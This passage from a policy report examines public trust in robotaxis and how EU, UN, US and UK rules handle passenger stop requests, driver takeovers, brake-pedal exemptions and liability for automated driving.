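Surveys show widespread unease about driverless cars, especially among people who have never been in one. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February, 71% said they would be not too comfortable or not at all comfortable riding in one (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*). Among people who had ridden in one, 40% would be extremely or very comfortable doing so, compared with 5% of the rest. *America meets the self-driving car* (Batur and Pendyala) found a similar gap in a survey of 8,567 adults in February and March, with 72% of past riders and 21% of others at least somewhat comfortable with riding alone.

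Some of the gap in trust between people who have ridden in robotaxis and people who haven't must come from who chooses to ride, rather than from the ride itself, because people who are terrified of robotaxis rarely book them. A pleasant ride is also weak evidence of safety. Suppose one car makes a dangerous mistake on 1 ride in 10,000 and another on 1 in 1,000. The chance of ten rides without such a mistake is 99.9% in the first car and 99.0% in the second. A passenger would probably feel equally at ease in both, even though the second makes dangerous mistakes ten times as often.

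Knowing more about the technology has not made people more confident. JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026) reports a confidence index of 39 out of 100 among 2,898 US vehicle owners, the same as in 2024. Over those two years, the share of people who could correctly identify full automation rose from 43% to 58%.

Attitudes in Britain are at least as unfavourable. In the Greater London Authority's June poll of 1,053 Londoners, *Autonomous Vehicles Polling* (2026), 42% opposed robotaxis in the city and 29% supported them. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found that Britons were the most wary of the eight nationalities, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars. But people can be uneasy for reasons other than the driving. The Londoners' most common worry was how the cars would respond to unexpected situations (48%), whereas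 Jervis (2026), in *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars*, reported in November that British people fear job losses most. Someone could judge a robotaxi's safety accurately and still object to it because of job losses.

These surveys measure how people feel about the cars, but none checks those feelings against how well the cars drive. They do show that inexperience alone doesn't explain the wish for control. In Batur and Pendyala's survey, three in four people wanted to be able to take manual control if something went wrong, and past riders wanted this just as much as everyone else. Distracted people did badly at this kind of emergency takeover in the simulators, whereas requesting a stop would need much less skill.

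Wanting control doesn't prove the 2017 paper's central claim, that having control makes people feel safer. Passengers in Omeiza's experiment could press buttons to report feeling confused, anxious or unsafe, but this didn't change how the car drove. A direct test could send three groups on the same rides, one with a working stop button, one with a button that did nothing, and one with no button. If the dummy button calmed people as much as the working one before anyone pressed either, the comfort would come from believing they had control. To see whether their trust was accurate, the researchers would have to have the car make an occasional mistake and count how often people pressed the button then and when nothing was wrong.

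## What control must the law give the people inside?

European Union rules for driverless vehicles require a way for occupants to request a stop, so a robotaxi with a dummy stop button could not lawfully get approval. But the rules don't require the car to slow down or give a cyclist more room when a passenger asks. Lawmakers have focused instead on when a person may take over the driving and who is responsible for it while the system drives.

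### Which rules are in force

On 24 June 2026, the United Nations' forum for vehicle regulations adopted two texts on automated driving, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. Their technical requirements are the same, but they enter national law by different routes. The Global Technical Regulation falls under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States. Members should start adopting some or all of a new regulation into national law, but they can also decline and tell the forum why, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. US support for the regulation therefore did not by itself give American passengers new rights.

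Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement under which countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals. It is still a draft in December, because a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gives the agreement's parties six months to object. The regulation will take effect around the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. In June, UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the new rules would take effect in roughly a month, which was too early for Regulation No. 185.

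A separate, non-binding guidance document will help manufacturers and authorities interpret both texts. It is still a draft, but the forum may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a page on a website that tracks vehicle rules.

The European Commission's binding 2022 regulation already covers the approval of vehicles that drive themselves within a predefined area or along a fixed route, and of cars that park themselves. National governments still regulate how these vehicles operate in traffic. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the 2022 regulation in March 2026, mainly to add requirements for self-parking cars, and left the rules on operators, changes of driving mode and occupants' stop requests unchanged. It also notes that the simplified approval scheme for driverless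 vehicles covers only 1,500 registrations per vehicle type per year. The Commission is starting to lift that limit, but only for self-parking.

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA mostly intervenes after the vehicles are on the road. Consumer Reports (2026), a non-profit that tests products, warned in comments to NHTSA that under this system a company's safety case, its documented argument that the car is safe, could become the company's own assurance, which no one else reviews. NHTSA is also updating its guidance on automated driving, possibly with chapters on remote assistance and on how people interact with the system. The guidance will be voluntary, and the public can comment until 31 July 2027.

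Britain passed the Automated Vehicles Act in May 2024, but most of the scheme depends on detailed regulations. In June 2025, the Department for Transport said it planned to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027 and to let companies pilot taxi and bus services without a safety driver from spring 2026.

### Who may take over the driving

Under the EU rules, nobody can take the wheel of a driverless vehicle while it is moving. A vehicle with a driver's seat can have both a manual and a fully automated mode, but it may switch between them only at a standstill. A frightened occupant who wants to drive must get the car to stop first. This avoids the hurried takeovers that went badly in the simulators, but it doesn't help someone who sees a danger the car has missed and has two seconds to act.

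The rules also provide for an on-board operator, such as a shuttle bus attendant, who has more authority than a passenger but may not drive either. The system still does the driving, whatever the operator asks.

| Person | What the EU rules let her do |
|---|---|
| Passenger | Request a stop, call a remote operator if the system relies on one, and get out once the vehicle is stationary |
| On-board operator | Switch the system on or off, request a stop, change the route or stopping points, and assist passengers |
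| On-board operator, at a standstill | Confirm a manoeuvre that the system proposes or, after a safety stop, ask it to creep to a better spot nearby at up to 6 km/h |
| Remote operator | Do the on-board operator's tasks from outside, where that is safe |
| Driver of a vehicle with two modes | Switch to manual at a standstill, then drive |

Even a vehicle with no normal manual mode may let someone move it manually after a safety stop, at no more than 6 km/h. They can do this from outside with a remote control if they stay within 10 metres and keep the vehicle in sight. This lets them clear a blocked tram track, but not finish the journey.

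Self-parking cars are a partial exception to the idea that occupants should leave the controls alone. The March amendment includes a test in which an occupant uses the driving controls while the car is parking itself, which it may do at up to 30 km/h. The test must show that the occupant can override the system or switch it off. The driving must then continue according to a strategy the manufacturer declared in advance, so grabbing the wheel doesn't necessarily make the occupant the driver.

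Level 3 cars have separate rules because their fallback users must be able to take over while the car is moving. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping and already applies in the EU, normally gives the fallback user at least 10 seconds after the alert before the car begins a safety stop. A car moving at 30 m/s travels 300 m in 10 seconds. Researchers have recommended allowing 5 to 15 seconds.

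The new UN texts extend this approach to automated driving generally. They distinguish features that need a fallback user from those that don't. If a feature needs one, the system must check that the user is ready before handing over control, and must bring the car to a mitigated risk condition if the user doesn't respond, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle cybersecurity company Autocrypt.

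How the system decides that someone is ready is still in dispute. In October, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, proposed several changes (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). One would require the person to be in a position to operate the controls, instead of requiring her to touch the steering wheel. Another would require her to respond appropriately to the handover before the system treats her as "suitably engaged". Such a response tests understanding better than a hand on the wheel or a glance at the road.

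The same group says that as soon as a handover begins, the car should suspend any activity it provides that is allowed only because the system is driving. A film on the dashboard would stop, but music could continue, and so could a film on the person's own phone. Leaving phones out is understandable because a carmaker can't easily control them, but the rule would then miss handheld devices, which were among the largest sources of delay in the takeover experiments.

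Another proposal concerns users who ask to drive. Its sponsors worry that readers could take the adopted wording to mean that the system must begin a handover whenever a user requests one. Under their proposal, a car that needs no fallback user could begin a handover only if it determined that the user was available to drive. If the user requested the handover but didn't engage in time, the car could keep driving and tell the user why. If the system had started the handover, the car would have to stop. A car that needs a fallback user would also have to stop if there wasn't enough time for a safe transition, rather than pass control to someone unprepared.

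These are proposals to amend the UN texts, and a working group has until January 2029 to deliver drafts. They all concern people who might drive, and none deals with a passenger who can't drive and only wants the car to stop.

Britain's Act uses the term "user-in-charge" for a person in the driving seat who is in a position to control the vehicle but isn't controlling it, because an authorised self-driving feature is engaged. If the feature can prompt her to take over, she is what this report calls a fallback user. The feature must give her enough time to take over, and the car must be able to cope safely if she doesn't. The Act also allows journeys with no user-in-charge, where everyone on board is a passenger and a licensed operator oversees the vehicle from elsewhere.

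### How much a stop request guarantees

The EU requires the system to give occupants a way to request a minimal risk manoeuvre (a safe stop). Automatic doors must unlock in an emergency once it is safe, and passengers must have a way out of the stationary vehicle. If the system relies on a remote operator, occupants must also be able to call that person through an audiovisual link.

During the manoeuvre, the vehicle should aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s², unless there is a severe failure. At that rate, it would stop from 13 m/s in about 21 m and a little over 3 seconds. If a van is again following 15 m behind and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the van would need to brake at about 5.1 m/s² to avoid a collision, which is hard but possible on a dry road. The EU limit is therefore a reasonable compromise between the gentle and violent stops considered earlier, although a driver following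 more closely might still hit the car.

The rule is weaker on where the car stops. The car must choose the safest possible place, given the traffic and the road, but the performance requirements set no deadline for finding one. A car like the Waymo that circled a Phoenix car park could keep looking for a better spot and still seem to comply. A limit on how long or how far the car can search would make the passenger's right more dependable, with an exception for places such as tunnels where stopping is especially dangerous.

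The rules for setting off again also fit a technical fault better than a frightened passenger. The vehicle may set off only after an operator or its own checks confirm that the cause of the stop is gone. A self-check can establish that a sensor works again but not that the passenger is happy to continue, and the rule doesn't mention asking her.

It may also be hard to prove afterwards that a car ignored a passenger. The EU rules require the vehicle to record the start of a minimal risk manoeuvre and, where appropriate, the reason, as well as what a remote operator asked the car to do. But a passenger's request is not on the list of events that the car must record. The car would record a stop made at her request, but there may be no record of a request it ignored. Consumer Reports wants American companies to report whether a car involved in a crash had asked a person to intervene, begun a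 safety stop or used remote assistance. Its minimum list doesn't include whether a passenger had asked the car to stop, though this would be inexpensive to add and would show investigators whether someone inside had noticed the danger first.

Britain's Act does not explicitly give passengers a right to stop the vehicle. Ministers could require a stop control through the conditions for authorising vehicles or licensing operators. For now, any such guarantee for British passengers has to come from those detailed rules or from the company's own design.

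### The dispute over brake pedals

American law has long guaranteed a means of braking to the driver, but not to passengers. The federal braking standard for light vehicles requires a foot control, so a car without a brake pedal needs an exemption. In June 2026, NHTSA proposed to drop the pedal requirement for vehicles without manual controls. In July, it approved an exemption covering up to 2,500 Zoox robotaxis over two years. These vehicles have no steering wheel or pedals. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, objected to the exemption.

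The best argument for keeping a brake pedal is that it can work independently of the driving software. In an ordinary car, pressing the brake slows the car even if the software detects a clear road. A touchscreen request usually has to pass through the system that may be making the mistake. An independent brake could have been valuable to Elliot Slade, whose Waymo drove into a freeway construction zone.

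But anyone who can reach a brake pedal can press it, including a child or a drunk passenger, and they can brake far harder than 4 m/s² with a lorry close behind. Someone in the back seat can't reach it at all. Waymo's converted cars still have steering wheels and pedals, yet the company tells riders not to touch them. A law that requires a pedal therefore doesn't ensure that passengers can use it, and removing the pedal makes little difference to passengers who were never allowed to press it.

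It would make more sense to regulate what the control does than what it looks like. The EU, for example, requires a way to request a stop but lets the manufacturer choose a button, a lever or something else. If NHTSA removes the pedal requirement without requiring a passenger stop control instead, each company will decide whether and how to provide one. Tesla and Zoox offer ways to stop, but these features are voluntary and can change with a software update.

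In its February comments, Consumer Reports argued that exemptions from the safety standards should be limited, based on evidence and open to scrutiny. It objected to letting a broad finding of "overall safety" replace compliance with specific, enforceable requirements. This matters for passengers because a robotaxi could have fewer crashes than human drivers overall and still be impossible to stop when it goes badly wrong. Such failures are rare, so whether passengers can stop the car would hardly affect its average safety record.

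One reply is that requirements written around a human driver can impose costs without making a driverless car any safer, and that a steering wheel nobody is allowed to use takes up space a wheelchair user might need. The UN forum has accepted part of this reasoning. UN News reported that, alongside the new texts, the forum amended roughly 90 existing regulations so that they also work for automated vehicles, including those without conventional controls.

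### Who answers for the driving

Consumer Reports treats the automated system as the driver whenever it is engaged. That is a sensible basis for safety standards, but software can't pay a fine or compensate an injured cyclist, so the law has to hold a person or a company responsible.

Britain's Act does this most explicitly. Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how the vehicle drives itself. The user-in-charge is immune from prosecution for offences that arise from the way the car drives, such as speeding or running a red light, but remains responsible for other things, including insurance. For injuries and damage, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer pay the victim first, without requiring the victim to prove what went wrong in the software, and then lets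 the insurer recover the money from whoever was at fault.

The immunity is least secure at a takeover. Once the car has asked the user-in-charge to drive and the time allowed has run out, she can become responsible even if she hasn't touched the controls. This gives her a strong reason to stay awake, but the threat of prosecution won't help a distracted person understand a complicated scene any faster. The rule is fair only if regulators set a period long enough for slow drivers as well as average ones. The October proposals to the UN would set a different cutoff for safety purposes, requiring the system to keep the car under safe control until the handover was complete.

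In the EU, the manufacturer must show that the system is free of unreasonable risk before the vehicle can get approval. For self-parking cars, the European Commission also makes the manufacturer solely responsible for meeting the new requirements, even if another company runs the service. Who compensates a victim is mostly a matter for national law rather than either of these rules. A new EU directive on product liability expressly counts software as a product and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It should make it easier to claim against a manufacturer when a defect in the driving software injures someone. In the United States, who pays depends largely on state law.

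None of this gives a company much reason to accept requests about driving style. If a passenger asks the car to overtake and it does, the system is still driving, and under British or EU rules the company would struggle to blame her for a bad overtake. This protects passengers in much the way McAllister and colleagues wanted when they said the car should accept only safe and legal requests. It also helps explain why robotaxi companies offer a stop button but no "hurry up" button.

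The EU rules also limit what a company could offer, even if it were willing to take the blame. The system must obey the traffic rules of the country it is in. It also must not prioritise the lives of people inside the vehicle over the lives of those outside, so it can hardly endanger a cyclist to save its passenger time.
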